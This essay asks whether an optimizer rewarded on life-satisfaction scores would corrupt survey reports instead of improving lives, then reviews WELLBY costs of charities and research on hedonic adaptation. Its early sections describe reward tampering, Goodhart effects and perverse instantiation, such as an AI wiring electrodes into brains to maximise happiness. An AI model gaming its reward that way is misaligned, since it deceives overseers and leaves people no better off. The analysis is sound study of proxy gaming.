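# Why corrupting wellbeing reports can be cheaper for an optimizer than improving lives

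## What is an optimizer choosing between when its target is a wellbeing score?

A wellbeing score summarizes how well people say their lives are going. Interviewers ask a sample of people to rate their lives, usually from 0 to 10, and statisticians average the answers for a town, a country or the participants in a program. Researchers have long used these scores to study what makes lives go better or worse. More recently, governments and charities have started using them to decide what to fund, and writers on artificial intelligence have discussed human happiness as a possible goal for machines. In these uses, the score is also a target that someone or something is trying to raise.

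An optimizer is any agent, human or machine, that searches for actions that raise a given score. A ministry with a happiness target and a machine-learning system rewarded for high user ratings are both examples. An optimizer whose target is a wellbeing score has two broad options. It can make people's lives better, so that they honestly give higher answers (improvement), or it can interfere with the steps that lead from a life to the published number while lives stay as they were (tampering). The cost argument holds that an optimizer will tend to choose tampering, because producing lasting gains in life satisfaction takes more resources than changing people's answers.

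### The questions and the average

Two survey questions matter most here. The OECD (2025), an organization of mostly rich countries that issues guidelines for official surveys, recommends asking: "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?" People answer with a number from 0 (not at all satisfied) to 10 (completely satisfied), and that number is their life satisfaction. The ladder question is another way to measure the same thing. Respondents imagine a ladder with steps from 0 to 10, where the top is the best possible life for them and the bottom the worst, and say which step they stand on now. The World Happiness Report bases its annual ranking of countries on the ladder question alone.

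The ranking is based on relatively few people in each country. In most countries, the polling company Gallup surveys about 1,000 people a year, by telephone or in person, and the World Happiness Report pools three years of answers to get at least 3,000. Our World in Data explains that Gallup draws samples to represent each nation and weights the answers, and the weighted average is the national score. Each score comes with a 95% confidence interval, a range that allows for chance differences in who was sampled. If a country's answers have a standard deviation of 2 points, a sample of 3,000 gives an interval of about 0.07 points on either side of the average.

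Because the score comes from a sample, an optimizer can raise it without improving life across the country. Ignoring the weights, a real rise of 0.1 points in a country of 50 million people adds up to 5 million points of life satisfaction, spread over the whole population. In the pooled sample of 3,000 people, the same rise adds up to only 300 points, which would result if 300 respondents each answered one step higher. An optimizer that knew in advance who would be in the sample could even produce this rise by helping only those people. Every recorded answer would then be true, but the average would still misdescribe the country.

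To compare policies, analysts also need a unit that accounts for how long a gain lasts. The WELLBY, short for wellbeing-adjusted life year, is one point of life satisfaction on the 0 to 10 scale, for one person, for one year. The Happier Lives Institute's *Living Review of WELLBY Cost-Effectiveness Analyses* (2026) compares charities in this unit, and HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) gives British officials a standard value of £13,000 per WELLBY in 2019 prices, within a range of £10,000 to £16,000. A program that raises life satisfaction by 0.2 points for two years gives each participant 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 WELLBYs, worth £5,200 before discounting the second year. The method assumes that a step from 3 to 4 is equal to a step from 7 to 8, and that a point is the same size for everybody.

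That £5,200 depends on how people answer. The Treasury guidance recommends good evidence that a program caused the change, ideally from a randomized trial. This is sound advice, but a trial that shows the program raised people's answers cannot by itself show whether their lives improved or they were coached to answer differently.

### The reporting chain

A published wellbeing average is the last step in a reporting chain: a person's life, their judgement of it, the answer they give, the answer on file, and the average that statisticians compute. An optimizer can improve the life and rely on the later steps to carry the change through to the average. It can also tamper with the chain at one of three later points.

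The instrument consists of the survey team's choices about wording, question order and whom to ask. The OECD tells survey designers to keep its exact phrasing and to put the life satisfaction question near the start, away from questions that stir strong emotions or influence how people answer, such as those on health or household finances. An optimizer could use the same advice to find ways to raise the score. For example, a hypothetical city might move the satisfaction question to just after one about the respondent's happiest memory.

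An optimizer might influence the respondents, the people who answer, by paying, frightening or coaching them, or by changing what they compare their lives with. For instance, a company might tell its staff that they will lose the holiday bonus if the team average is low. Improvement and tampering are hardest to tell apart when the optimizer acts on respondents, because some things that change a person's judgement without changing their circumstances, such as treatment for depression, plausibly do make their life better.

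The record is the stored version of a person's answer. The OECD recommends reporting the mean of all responses, excluding missing values, so an official could raise the average by reclassifying every answer below 3 as missing.

Frey and Gallus (2013) warned in *Political economy of happiness* that a government charged with raising a national happiness index has strong incentives to manipulate it and many ways of doing so. Computer scientists study a parallel problem called reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the process that computes its reward.

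### Drift and push

The score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for a goal that nobody can observe directly. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) explains why a programmer who wants a machine to promote happiness needs something like it. Programming languages have no built-in term for happiness, and defining it in other abstract words does not help, because the definition must end in mathematical operators and the contents of memory. An average of survey answers is already a number. A ministry has a milder version of the same problem, since it can enter an average score of 6.8 in a spreadsheet but not "better lives".

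Goodhart's law, the general warning about proxies, is usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" (quoted in Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*). The economist Charles Goodhart made a narrower claim in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it to control things. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) says that Campbell's law arguably came first. Campbell's law fits wellbeing scores more closely, since it holds that the more heavily decisions depend on a social indicator, the more people will corrupt the indicator and the activity it was meant to monitor.

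These slogans cover several mechanisms, which Manheim and Garrabrant separated. Two of them matter for the cost argument.

In the simplest case, the score differs from the goal by chance. The measured score is M = G + e, where G is the true goal and e is random error. Choosing the option with the highest M therefore selects partly for high G and partly for lucky error. Suppose a city tries ten programs, each of which truly adds 0.1 points to life satisfaction, and measures each with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is also 0.1. On average, the program with the highest measured gain will seem to add about 0.25 points. The city overestimates the gain, but nobody has tampered with the reports, and the residents still get their 0.1 points. Larger samples reduce the error and therefore the overestimate.

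In the other mechanism, somebody changes the score directly. Manheim and Garrabrant call the plainest form metric manipulation, in which the person in charge sets the metric M and leaves the goal G where it was, like a teacher who changes the grades without teaching anything. The city's list could have an eleventh option, an edit to the data file that raises the average by 0.5 and helps nobody. If the city ranked its options by score, the edit would come first by a wide margin. The gap between score and goal would then depend on how far the optimizer can move the score rather than on luck, so a larger sample would not protect against it. Where the score is easy to change, the gap may be very wide.

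An optimizer can favor corrupted reports without any wish to deceive. Arbital's article on what Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI alignment, named Goodhart's curse says that an agent neutrally seeking high values of a proxy will tend to find the places where the proxy exceeds the true goal, because high proxy values are common there. A wider search takes in more of these places. The same article says that nobody has convincingly written out the exact conditions under which this happens. If the goal and proxy follow a joint normal distribution with a positive correlation, for example, choosing the highest proxy value is still the best way to get a high value of the goal. The problem therefore requires both an imperfect proxy and options that raise the score a great deal while doing little or nothing for the goal, and the reporting chain is one obvious place to look for such options.

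### Perverse instantiation

The worry about machines comes partly from Bostrom's idea of perverse instantiation, in which an AI system achieves its literal goal in a way that the people who set the goal would reject. John Danaher describes the best-known case in a summary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. Programmers tell a highly capable system to make people smile, expecting it to tell jokes, and it paralyzes everyone's facial muscles into a permanent grin. If they forbid it to interfere with the muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. If they change the goal to making people happy, it implants electrodes in the brain's pleasure centers.

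Bostrom argues that a clever system may well know what its programmers meant and still not do it. Its goal is to make people happy, and carrying out what the programmers meant is a different goal, which they did not give it. Similarly, the official who reclassifies low answers as missing understands perfectly well what the survey is for.

Danaher emphasizes that programmers cannot anticipate every way of reaching a goal. He adds that inventing jokes might be laborious for a machine, and paralysis far more efficient. That remark is close to the argument that corrupting wellbeing reports can take less effort than improving lives, though neither it nor the story around it quantifies the effort. The idea that wishes go wrong is much older. Katja Grace, in the reading-group post *Superintelligence 12*, traces it to genies and King Midas.

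Wolf-Brenner, in *Make Us Smile! AI and the Violation of Human Intentions*, objects that the concept relies on a vague notion of intention. People use AI precisely because it finds solutions they had not thought of. The designers of the Go program AlphaGo did not intend the move that astonished them, and nobody thought it perverse. The objection is fair to Bostrom's wording, but it is weaker for a wellbeing score, where the test for tampering is whether lives got better, regardless of what the designers expected. In one of Wolf-Brenner's own examples, a system raises schoolchildren's grades by giving them the answers to the next test. One can see what is wrong without settling what anybody intended, because the children have learned nothing. The electrodes are a harder case because they change how people feel as well as what they would report, so whether they count as tampering depends on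 what one thinks a good life is.

### The argument in four premises

The cost argument has no single author. Put together from these sources, it runs as follows.

1. The optimizer gains when the score rises.
2. Lasting real gains in life satisfaction are expensive.
3. Tampering is available to the optimizer and costs less for the same rise in the score.
4. Nothing else in the optimizer's objective or surroundings charges it for tampering.

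Therefore the optimizer tampers.

Each premise is either an empirical claim or a condition that holds only in some settings. Whoever sets the target determines whether the first premise holds. A developer can make it true by training a system on survey answers, and a parliament can make it nearly true by tying a minister's budget to the index. It is false for a government that publishes a happiness figure and then ignores it.

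The second premise is a question for economists and psychologists. It could be false in places where cheap help greatly improves people's lives, and much depends on what counts as "lasting". Duration also matters for the third premise, because an answer that someone has coaxed upward this year may slip back next year, and the optimizer would then have to raise it again. The third premise also fails where the optimizer has no access, though a ministry that cannot alter an independent statistical office's files may still be able to influence the people who answer.

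Institutions can make premise 4 false more directly than they can any other premise. Auditors, prosecutors, rival surveys and an official's own conscience all deter tampering. For a machine, the deterrent could be a penalty in its reward function, the rule that turns what is observed into the score the system learns to maximize. How large the penalty must be depends on how much less effort it takes to corrupt the reports than to improve lives.

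Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion follows only if the optimizer finds the easier option of altering records. A system that learns purely by trial and error repeats whatever has raised its score before, so how easy it is to alter a record doesn't affect its behavior until it happens to alter one. A system that plans ahead using a model of how the survey office works could find that option without trying it first.

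## What does it cost to raise life satisfaction by improving lives?

Published prices for one WELLBY range from under $10 to tens of thousands of dollars. The cost argument requires improving lives to be expensive, so it depends heavily on which of these prices an optimizer faces.

The Happier Lives Institute gives typical differences in life satisfaction for high-income countries. People with depression score about 1.3 points lower than others, and unemployed people about 0.5 points lower. Doubling someone's income is associated with a gain of about 0.2 points, and marriage with a gain of 0.3 points one year after the wedding. These are mostly associations, so finding someone a job may not raise their score by the full half point. Still, a one-point gain is evidently large, more than most people would get from finding work and doubling their income together.

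### Lottery prizes in Sweden

Lotteries offer unusually clean evidence on how money affects life satisfaction, because chance decides who wins. *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini, 2020) surveyed Swedish players 5 to 22 years after the draw. The 3,362 players in the sample had won a total of $277 million after tax.

Some of the players belonged to a monthly subscription lottery. For each big winner, the researchers picked four non-winners of the same sex and birth year who held the same number of tickets. The other players had won a scratch-card game that sends its winners to a television show, where another draw sets the size of their prize. The researchers compared only players who had faced the same odds, so later differences in life satisfaction should come from the money.

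Statistics Sweden mailed the questionnaire in 2016 with a letter that did not mention lotteries, so winners had no hint that the survey was about their winnings. The response rate was 69%, and bigger winners were neither more nor less likely to reply. The researchers had published their analysis plan before they saw any data.

Each $100,000 in prize money raised life satisfaction by 0.037 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.014. Lindqvist and colleagues gave the standard deviation of players' answers as 1.93 in the 2018 working-paper version, so the gain was about 0.07 points on the 0 to 10 scale, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.02 to 0.12. A $100,000 prize would take the average player from 7.21 to about 7.28. A gain of half a point, which is the gap between unemployed people and others, would take a prize of around $700,000.

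The cost per WELLBY also depends on how long the gain lasts, and this gain showed no sign of fading over the years the survey covered. If it lasts 20 years, a $100,000 prize produces 0.07 × 20 = 1.4 WELLBYs, at about $70,000 each. The confidence interval implies a range of $40,000 to $270,000. For comparison, the British Treasury's standard value is around $16,000 per WELLBY.

The $70,000 figure is rough and could be too high or too low. The survey measured only the winners, so if a winner's partner gained just as much, the cost would halve. But a prize makes people richer than their neighbors as well as richer than before, and the study cannot separate the two effects. A government that made everybody richer at once might therefore raise life satisfaction less per dollar. The estimated effects on happiness and mental health were less than half as large, and neither was distinguishable from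 zero, so a score built on those questions would be even harder to raise with cash.

Economists commonly assume that life satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, so each doubling of income adds the same amount. If a doubling adds 0.2 points, a 1% raise adds about 0.003 points at any income. For a household on $50,000 a year, that raise costs $500, or about $170,000 per WELLBY. For a household on $1,000, it costs $10, or about $3,500 per WELLBY. The lottery results imply a stronger effect, around half a point per doubling, which would lower the costs to about $70,000 and $1,400 per WELLBY. Either way, the richer household costs 50 times as much to help because it has 50 times the income.

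### Charities from $9 to $8,691 per WELLBY

Some charities improve lives far more per dollar than cash transfers do. The Happier Lives Institute's review, last updated in March 2026, covers 24 charity evaluations, with costs ranging from $9.49 to $8,691 per WELLBY, a 916-fold difference.

Pure Earth's campaign against lead exposure in Ghana is at the cheap end. The Happier Lives Institute estimates that it costs $0.23 per person and yields 0.025 WELLBYs, a tiny benefit for each of a great many people. No randomized trial supports the estimated benefit. Football Beyond Borders, a British charity that offers schoolchildren football, tutoring and counseling, is at the expensive end. *Giving to others* (Plant, McGuire and colleagues, 2025) explains why. An evaluation found a gain of 0.15 points and assumed it would last one year, which makes 360 WELLBYs for 2,401 students. The program cost £2.5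 million, so each WELLBY cost £6,953, or $8,691.

StrongMinds and a similar charity, Friendship Bench, are the best-studied of the cheap options. StrongMinds trains community health workers, rather than professional therapists, to lead group therapy for people with depression, mainly in Uganda and Zambia. Each group meets for 90 minutes a week for six weeks. *The wellbeing cost-effectiveness of StrongMinds and Friendship Bench* (McGuire, Dupret and colleagues, 2024) puts the cost at $44.56 per person and the benefit at 1.80 WELLBYs, which works out to about $25 per WELLBY. The 1.80 is a total over several years and includes benefits to the rest of the household, so it does not mean that each client's life satisfaction rises by 1.8 points.

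Friendship Bench offers people in Zimbabwe up to six sessions of individual therapy. It costs $16.50 and yields 0.80 WELLBYs per client, or about $21 per WELLBY. Clients attend only 1.12 sessions on average. McGuire and colleagues adjust for this low attendance and call it their biggest uncertainty about the charity.

GiveDirectly, which sends cash to very poor households, is the institute's benchmark. A $1,000 transfer costs $1,221 with overheads and produces 9.2 WELLBYs, or about $132 each. A transfer does roughly five times as much good as a course of therapy, but costs 27 times as much. However, the two charities serve different people. StrongMinds selects people with depression, while GiveDirectly helps anyone below a wealth threshold, and therapy would do much less for an average poor person who is not depressed.

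| Way of improving lives | Cost per person | WELLBYs per person | Cost per WELLBY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendship Bench, Zimbabwe | $16.50 | 0.80 | $21 |
| StrongMinds, Uganda and Zambia | $44.56 | 1.80 | $25 |
| GiveDirectly, poor countries | $1,221 | 9.2 | $132 |
| Football Beyond Borders, Britain | about $1,300 | 0.15 | $8,691 |
| Cash for homeless people, Vancouver | $6,667 | 0.33 | $19,994 |
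| Lottery prize, Sweden | $100,000 | 1.4 if the gain lasts 20 years | about $70,000 |

Delivery costs explain much of the spread. Plant and colleagues cite an estimate that giving homeless people in rich countries housing and support costs about $23,000 per person and yields 0.67 WELLBYs. The institute credits StrongMinds with a larger benefit, and the housing program costs around 500 times as much. Therapy led by community workers in Uganda avoids high wages and high rents.

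The cost also depends on how neglected a problem is. In low- and middle-income countries, only 8% of people with depression get any treatment and 3% get adequate treatment, according to figures the Happier Lives Institute cites. A charity there can find many people with a serious problem that nobody has tried to treat.

Some of the gap comes from which charities the evaluators chose. The Happier Lives Institute looks for the cheapest ways to raise wellbeing and concentrates on poor countries, while the other three evaluators mostly assessed British charities that had asked for an evaluation or were convenient to study. Plant and colleagues found an average cost of $18 per WELLBY for the five best charities in their sample, all in poorer countries, compared with $2,553 for seven in Britain. The estimates also differ in which benefits they include. The StrongMinds estimate includes four years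 of benefits for the whole household, while the Football Beyond Borders estimate includes one year for the students alone. But even with four years of undiminished benefits, Football Beyond Borders would cost about $2,200 per WELLBY, nearly 90 times as much as StrongMinds.

Rich countries have some cheap options too. Action for Happiness ran a six-week course in Britain for £80 per participant, and in a randomized trial with 146 people it raised life satisfaction by about one point when measured two months later. If that gain lasts a year, a WELLBY costs about $100. The trial was small, though, and the charity has since moved its courses online. The course also works on people's outlook rather than their circumstances, so it's debatable how much of the gain counts as improving their lives. Depression treatment is a less debatable case. Plant and colleagues cite an estimate that publicly funded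 therapy in Britain has a negative cost per WELLBY, because it saves the government more than it costs. Help seems to be cheap where people have a serious, treatable problem that nobody has dealt with, which is more common in poor countries.

### The dispute over StrongMinds

Evaluators can differ widely on figures like $25. In March 2023 GiveWell, an American nonprofit that researches where donations do the most good, published a skeptical assessment of the institute's earlier estimate for StrongMinds. At the time, the institute estimated that each treatment produced 13.2 WELLBYs and cost $170, or about $13 per WELLBY. GiveWell's best guess was 1.8 WELLBYs at $105, or about $59 per WELLBY.

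GiveWell accepted the initial improvement of 0.8 standard deviations in depression scores but discounted it. It multiplied the effect by 0.8 because participants might report feeling better to please the researchers, by 0.85 because journals tend to publish successful trials, and by 0.75 because programs often do worse at scale than in trials. It also assumed that the benefits would fade sooner. After these adjustments, the recipient's total gain was 0.69 standard deviations for one year, compared with the institute's 1.7.

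GiveWell's lower estimate of the benefit to the rest of the household made a bigger difference. The institute had assumed that each other member of the household gains 53% as much as the person in therapy. GiveWell thought 15% was more likely, partly because two of the three studies behind the 53% involved children with severe health problems, who may depend on their parents more than most children do. Finally, GiveWell converted each standard deviation into 1.56 points of life satisfaction instead of 2.17, because it doubted that relief from depression carries over fully into life satisfaction and expected answers to vary less among people who all start out depressed.

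GiveWell acknowledged how uncertain its estimate was, giving a range of 3 to 57 WELLBYs per $1,000, or about $330 to $18 per WELLBY.

The institute replied within days in its *Response to GiveWell's assessment of StrongMinds* (2023), objecting that GiveWell's reduction came from researchers' judgments rather than new evidence. By then it had corrected an error in its household figures and claimed 10.5 WELLBYs per treatment, so GiveWell's estimate of 1.8 was 83% lower. The institute thought the evidence clearly supported only 5% of that reduction. It found another 45% or so plausible but of uncertain size. It disagreed with about 35%, which concerned the household, and thought the evidence did not support the remaining 15%, which concerned duration. The institute's quick check of data also suggested that life satisfaction varies more among people with depression, which would remove one of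 GiveWell's discounts.

They also disagreed about participants who tell researchers what they want to hear. The institute cited experiments in which surveyors reveal the answer they expect, which usually find small effects. GiveWell answered that a surveyor's hint is unlikely to undo a belief formed over weeks of therapy. People who have taken a course that is supposed to help may therefore report that it did, whatever the surveyor tells them. I think this limits what those experiments can show, but it doesn't establish that the discount should be 20%.

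By November 2024 the institute's estimate had fallen to 1.80 WELLBYs per person, almost exactly the figure GiveWell had reached by applying discounts the institute considered mostly unproven. The two used different methods, so the match may be partly luck. Their estimates of the cost per WELLBY still differ because StrongMinds was spending far less per person by the time the institute updated its work.

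The new estimate also has a weakness, because the only randomized trial of a StrongMinds program, reported in a 2024 working paper by Baird and colleagues, found very small effects. On that trial's results alone, a WELLBY would cost about $144, slightly more than through cash transfers. McGuire and colleagues gave the trial 20% of the weight and the rest to 84 trials of psychotherapy in poorer countries and StrongMinds' own records. They limited the trial's weight because it tested a 2019 pilot in which a partner organization ran the groups, the facilitators were young and inexperienced, and 44% of the adolescents never attended. But StrongMinds now resembles that pilot in some ways, since it relies on government partners and adolescents make up a large share of the people it treats.

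The charity's own figures show a much larger gain. StrongMinds' *2026 Q2 Report* (2026) gives an average ladder score of 3.1 before therapy and 7.5 a year after it. Six weeks of group meetings probably did not cause a rise that large. The later score is more than twice Uganda's national average of 3.5, and above the 7.21 that Swedish lottery players gave on a similar question. There was no control group, people tend to seek help when they feel worst, and some would have recovered anyway. Grateful clients may also give generous answers. McGuire and colleagues put little weight on such before-and-after data. In 2025, StrongMinds began a pilot for a randomized trial of its six-week program, and the trial should give a better estimate of the effect.

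### Why the next WELLBY costs more

Even if the $25 figure is right, it is only the cost of the next WELLBY at the current scale. A funder who starts with the cheapest options will eventually use them up, because a charity can treat only so many people and those it cures don't need to be cured again.

The institute lists how much more money four of its recommended charities could use: $4 million for StrongMinds, $3.9 million for Friendship Bench, $1.5 million for Pure Earth and $0.4 million for Taimaka, which treats malnourished children. Filling all four gaps would cost about $9.8 million and, on the institute's estimates, produce some 540,000 WELLBYs at $18 each. That is about a ninth of what a funder would need to produce 5 million WELLBYs anywhere in the world, the equivalent of raising life satisfaction by 0.1 points for a year in a country of 50 million people. Buying the rest through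 cash transfers at $132 each, about seven times as much per WELLBY, would cost about $590 million more.

GiveWell has run into the same problem. It expects to grant more than $1 billion in 2026, up from $418 million in 2025, according to GiveWell's *Help Us Respond to Enormous Global Needs* and related posts. With more to spend, GiveWell lowered its threshold for funding a program from 8 times its benchmark to 6 times. The weakest program it will now accept can therefore cost a third more for the same amount of good. GiveWell measures good in its own units, but the same reasoning applies to WELLBYs. The cost rises at different rates in different fields. Coefficient Giving, a large funder that supports GiveWell's recommendations, thinks GiveWell's options worsen more slowly than its own as spending grows.

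Growth can also make help cheaper for a while. StrongMinds treated about 42,000 people in 2021 at $134 each, and 745,000 in 2025 at $15 each. In the first half of 2026 the cost fell to $10.55. If every client still gained 1.80 WELLBYs, each WELLBY would now cost about $6. No trial has shown that they do, and GiveWell's worry about quality at scale is stronger for a program that has grown this fast. StrongMinds' *2025 Q4 report* (2026) attributes some of the saving to governments sharing the costs, so part of it is a shift in who pays. *StrongMinds: Organisation-specific factors*, by SoGive, another charity evaluator, raised an earlier figure of $64 per person to about $73 to account for partners' contributions.

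Premise 2 of the cost argument, that lasting real gains are expensive, therefore depends on whose answers go into the score and how far the optimizer wants to raise it. The premise mostly holds for comfortable people. A Swedish ministry could start by treating residents with untreated depression, but after that, further gains would cost closer to what they did in the lottery study, and paying for therapy in Uganda would not raise Sweden's average. The premise can be false for the worst off, because an optimizer with a worldwide target could buy real improvement for tens of dollars per WELLBY, at least until it ran out of cheap opportunities.

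## Do gains in life satisfaction last?

Studies that followed the same people for years found that some gains and losses in life satisfaction fade quickly while others persist. A gain that fades costs more per WELLBY than an equal gain that lasts. Before these studies, some psychologists thought that nearly all gains fade completely. If they were right, premise 2 of the cost argument would hold everywhere, because no amount of money could buy a lasting rise in life satisfaction.

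### Adaptation and the set point

Hedonic adaptation is the fading of a gain or loss in wellbeing as a person gets used to new circumstances. Someone who moves from a noisy street to a quiet one may enjoy the silence for a month and then stop noticing it. According to some theories, people return after good or bad events to a personal level of wellbeing, called the set point.

Frederick and Loewenstein proposed a simple model of adaptation in 1999, which Luhmann and Intelisano (2018) describe in *Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being*. People judge their circumstances, X, against a standard called the adaptation level, AL, which shifts with experience:

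AL(t) = a × X(t−1) + (1 − a) × AL(t−1)

The number a is the speed of adaptation, from 0 (the standard never moves) to 1 (only the last period counts). A person's response is u(t) = c + f(X(t) − AL(t)), where f rises with the gap between the person's circumstances, X(t), and their standard, AL(t). The constant c does not depend on this comparison.

Suppose someone's circumstances improve by one unit and stay that way, and a is 0.5 per year. At first the gap is 1. A year later the standard has moved halfway toward the new circumstances, so the gap is 0.5. After two years it is 0.25, and after k years it is (1 − a)^k. If f is close to a straight line, the gain in wellbeing shrinks in the same proportion. Frederick and Loewenstein kept c constant over time because they thought that some things feel good or bad however used to them a person is. The model therefore allows for both complete adaptation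 and none. Data are needed to estimate a and c for a particular change.

### The treadmill, the lottery winners and the twins

Brickman and Campbell argued in 1971 that improving people's circumstances raises their happiness only temporarily. In their account, people compare each experience with their own past, with other parts of their lives and with what others have, and every improvement raises the standard for the next. People therefore need constant improvements to stay satisfied, a situation Brickman and Campbell called a hedonic treadmill. They even concluded that the happiest adults would be those with moderately unhappy childhoods, because such people start with a low standard.

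The best-known evidence is a 1978 study in which Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman compared 22 winners of the Illinois State Lottery with 29 people paralyzed in accidents and 22 controls. The winners were not significantly happier than the controls. The accident victims were less happy than either group, but their average rating was still above the midpoint of the scale.

The accident victims were about 0.75 standard deviations less happy than the controls, a large and statistically significant difference. Later writers nevertheless took the study to show that neither event matters in the long run. Replication Index's *Life-Events, Adaptation, and SWB* (2026), a textbook chapter by the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack, quotes an influential 1984 review that described quadriplegics as no less happy than controls.

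The lottery result is also weak because the study included so few people. Schimmack calls the winnings modest, but Lindqvist and colleagues give an average prize of $1.18 million. They also converted the 1978 result into an effect of 0.014 standard deviations of happiness per $100,000, with a standard error of 0.025. For the average prize, that is a gain of about 0.17 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.4 to +0.7, so the study could not distinguish a serious loss of happiness from a large gain. The 1978 researchers also did not know how happy anyone had been before the win or the accident, so they could not observe adaptation.

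The third piece of evidence was a 1996 twin study by Lykken and Tellegen, who popularized the term "set point". They estimated that genes account for 80% of the differences between people in the stable part of wellbeing. They also found that a twin's wellbeing predicted a person's wellbeing better than the person's social and economic circumstances did. They suggested that trying to be happier may be "as futile as trying to be taller".

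The 80% figure excludes everything that fluctuates. According to a meta-analysis that Luhmann and Intelisano cite, stable influences explain about 52% of the variation in life satisfaction. Multiplying the two puts the genetic share of the total variation at roughly 42%, close to the 30% to 40% that twin studies find on average. Heritability also describes differences among people in their existing circumstances, so it is a poor guide to how they would respond to new ones. Height, for example, is strongly heritable, yet average heights rose in many countries during the twentieth century as people ate better. Long-running surveys suggest that life satisfaction can change too, since about 20% of participants show significant, lasting changes over several years.

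### What happened to people after major events

A panel study surveys the same people repeatedly, so researchers can compare their answers from before and after an event. Germany's Socio-Economic Panel has asked about life satisfaction every year since 1984. The psychologist Richard Lucas used it and a similar British panel to test the set-point theory, and concluded in *Adaptation and the Set-Point Model of Subjective Well-Being* (2007) that adaptation occurs but is not inevitable.

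How long a change in life satisfaction lasts depends on the event. People who married returned to their earlier level within about two years, and people who lost a spouse took about seven, according to a summary of Lucas's work in the Association for Psychological Science's *Life's Ups and Downs May Stick*. People who divorced did not fully recover on average. *Is Lasting Change Possible?* (Armenta, Jacobs Bao and colleagues, 2014) adds that divorced people's life satisfaction had begun to fall years before the divorce and leveled off about five years after it. Disability also left a lasting loss, even after Lucas adjusted for changes in income and employment, and the loss was larger for severe disabilities.

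In *Unemployment alters the set point for life satisfaction* (2004), Lucas and three co-authors analyzed 15 years of answers from more than 24,000 Germans. The life satisfaction of people who lost their jobs recovered only partly, even after they found new work. People who had been unemployed before reacted just as badly the next time, although adaptation theory implies that experience should weaken the reaction.

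Using twenty waves of data from the same German panel, Clark, Diener and colleagues, including Lucas, could not reject complete adaptation to marriage, divorce, widowhood, the birth of a child or a layoff. The main exception was men's unemployment. These results don't prove that adaptation was complete, because a small lasting effect may be too hard to detect, but they do make the claims about divorce and widowhood less secure.

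*Subjective well-being and adaptation to life events* (Luhmann, Hofmann and colleagues, 2012) is a meta-analysis of longitudinal data from 188 publications, covering 313 samples and 65,911 people. It included four family events (marriage, divorce, bereavement and childbirth) and four work events (unemployment, reemployment, retirement and relocation). These events mostly had stronger and more consistent effects on life satisfaction than on day-to-day feelings. Whether people usually regard an event as desirable did not explain the differences between events. After childbirth, for instance, parents' life satisfaction rose and then quickly fell back, while their positive emotions dropped at first and then increased.

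Drawing on this meta-analysis and other reviews, Luhmann and Intelisano concluded that people adapt to marriage, childbirth and divorce within a few years and to bereavement more slowly, while the effects of unemployment and disability are more permanent. People have less to adapt to after retiring or starting a new job. In *Life events and personality trait change*, Haehner, Krämer and colleagues (2025) analyzed seven panels and found no significant change in life satisfaction around retirement and a rise of only 0.02 standard deviations after starting a new job. Germans who moved house became more satisfied with their housing and stayed that way for at least five years, but Schimmack and a colleague found almost no change in their overall life satisfaction.

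Haehner and colleagues analyzed data from 196,256 people in Australia, Germany, the Netherlands and the United States. They compared each person's answers around an event with that person's answers at other times, adjusting for age. The table shows their results, in standard deviations of life satisfaction, beside the earlier findings. A dash means they found no statistically significant change.

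| Event | Earlier panel findings | One year after | Two years after | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marriage | Full return in about 2 years | +0.22 | +0.19 | +0.02 |
| Childbirth | Full return within 2 years | +0.16 | +0.08 | – |
| Divorce | Partial return, though full return not ruled out | – | – | +0.02 |
| Widowhood | Full or nearly full return in 7 to 8 years | −0.47 | −0.26 | – |
| Unemployment | Partial return | −0.15 | −0.08 | – |
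| Disability | Partial return at best | Not studied | Not studied | Not studied |

The divorce row looks odd because life satisfaction falls before the divorce. It was 0.22 standard deviations below normal two years before and 0.25 below one year before. Haehner and colleagues analyzed separation as a different event, and it lowered life satisfaction by 0.26 standard deviations in the following year.

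The new results suggest that unemployment does not do permanent harm, since the loss is no longer detectable after two years. But the analysis follows everybody who became unemployed, and many of them presumably found work in the meantime. People who remain unemployed seem to adapt very little. *The Impact of Unemployment on Cognitive, Affective and Eudaimonic Well-Being Facets* (Lawes et al., 2024) found generally stable wellbeing during the first months of unemployment, with no sign of short-term adaptation. Schimmack likewise concludes from the wider literature that life satisfaction stays low during unemployment and recovers with a new job. Later work with better controls did not find the lasting harm that Lucas and his co-authors reported.

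Economic conditions may also matter. In *Life Events and Life Satisfaction*, Krämer, Rohrer and colleagues (2025) modeled 41,402 events in the lives of 40,121 Germans, accounting for earlier events, and again found that unemployment lowers life satisfaction. In an interview for Dolan's *Happiness and life events* (2024), Krämer called the decreases "relatively small and transient" and said that unemployment hurt more in the 1990s and early 2000s, when German jobs were scarcer. Ghose, Krämer and colleagues (2025) report in *How Spousal Bereavement Shapes Life Satisfaction* that recovery from losing a spouse has also become faster, by about 0.1 standard deviations per decade, so older data may understate how quickly people adapt today.

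The measured effect of marriage on life satisfaction depends on the baseline. Many couples live together before they marry, so their answers in the years before the wedding already include much of the benefit of having a partner. A return to that level doesn't show whether the partnership still makes them happier. Luhmann and Intelisano describe a study that compared newlyweds with similar people who stayed unmarried. The newlyweds returned to their earlier level, but the unmarried people's life satisfaction fell over the same years, so marriage left people permanently better off than they would otherwise have been. Counting WELLBYs requires this kind of comparison with people who stayed unmarried.

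Partnership itself seems to have a lasting effect. In Schimmack's analysis of German data, people with a partner rated their life satisfaction about half a point higher in 2008 than people without one. Those who had a partner throughout the next eight years averaged 7.27, while those who had none averaged 6.70. People who were single in 2008 but had a partner in 2012 and 2016 averaged 7.30. Happier people may find partners more easily, which would explain some of the gap. *Mapping Life Satisfaction Over the First Years of Cohabitation* avoids part of this problem by studying single people in Britain and Germany who moved in with a partner and comparing each person's life satisfaction at different times. It found a gain of up to 0.48 standard deviations in the year of the move, but no clear evidence that the gain lasts three years.

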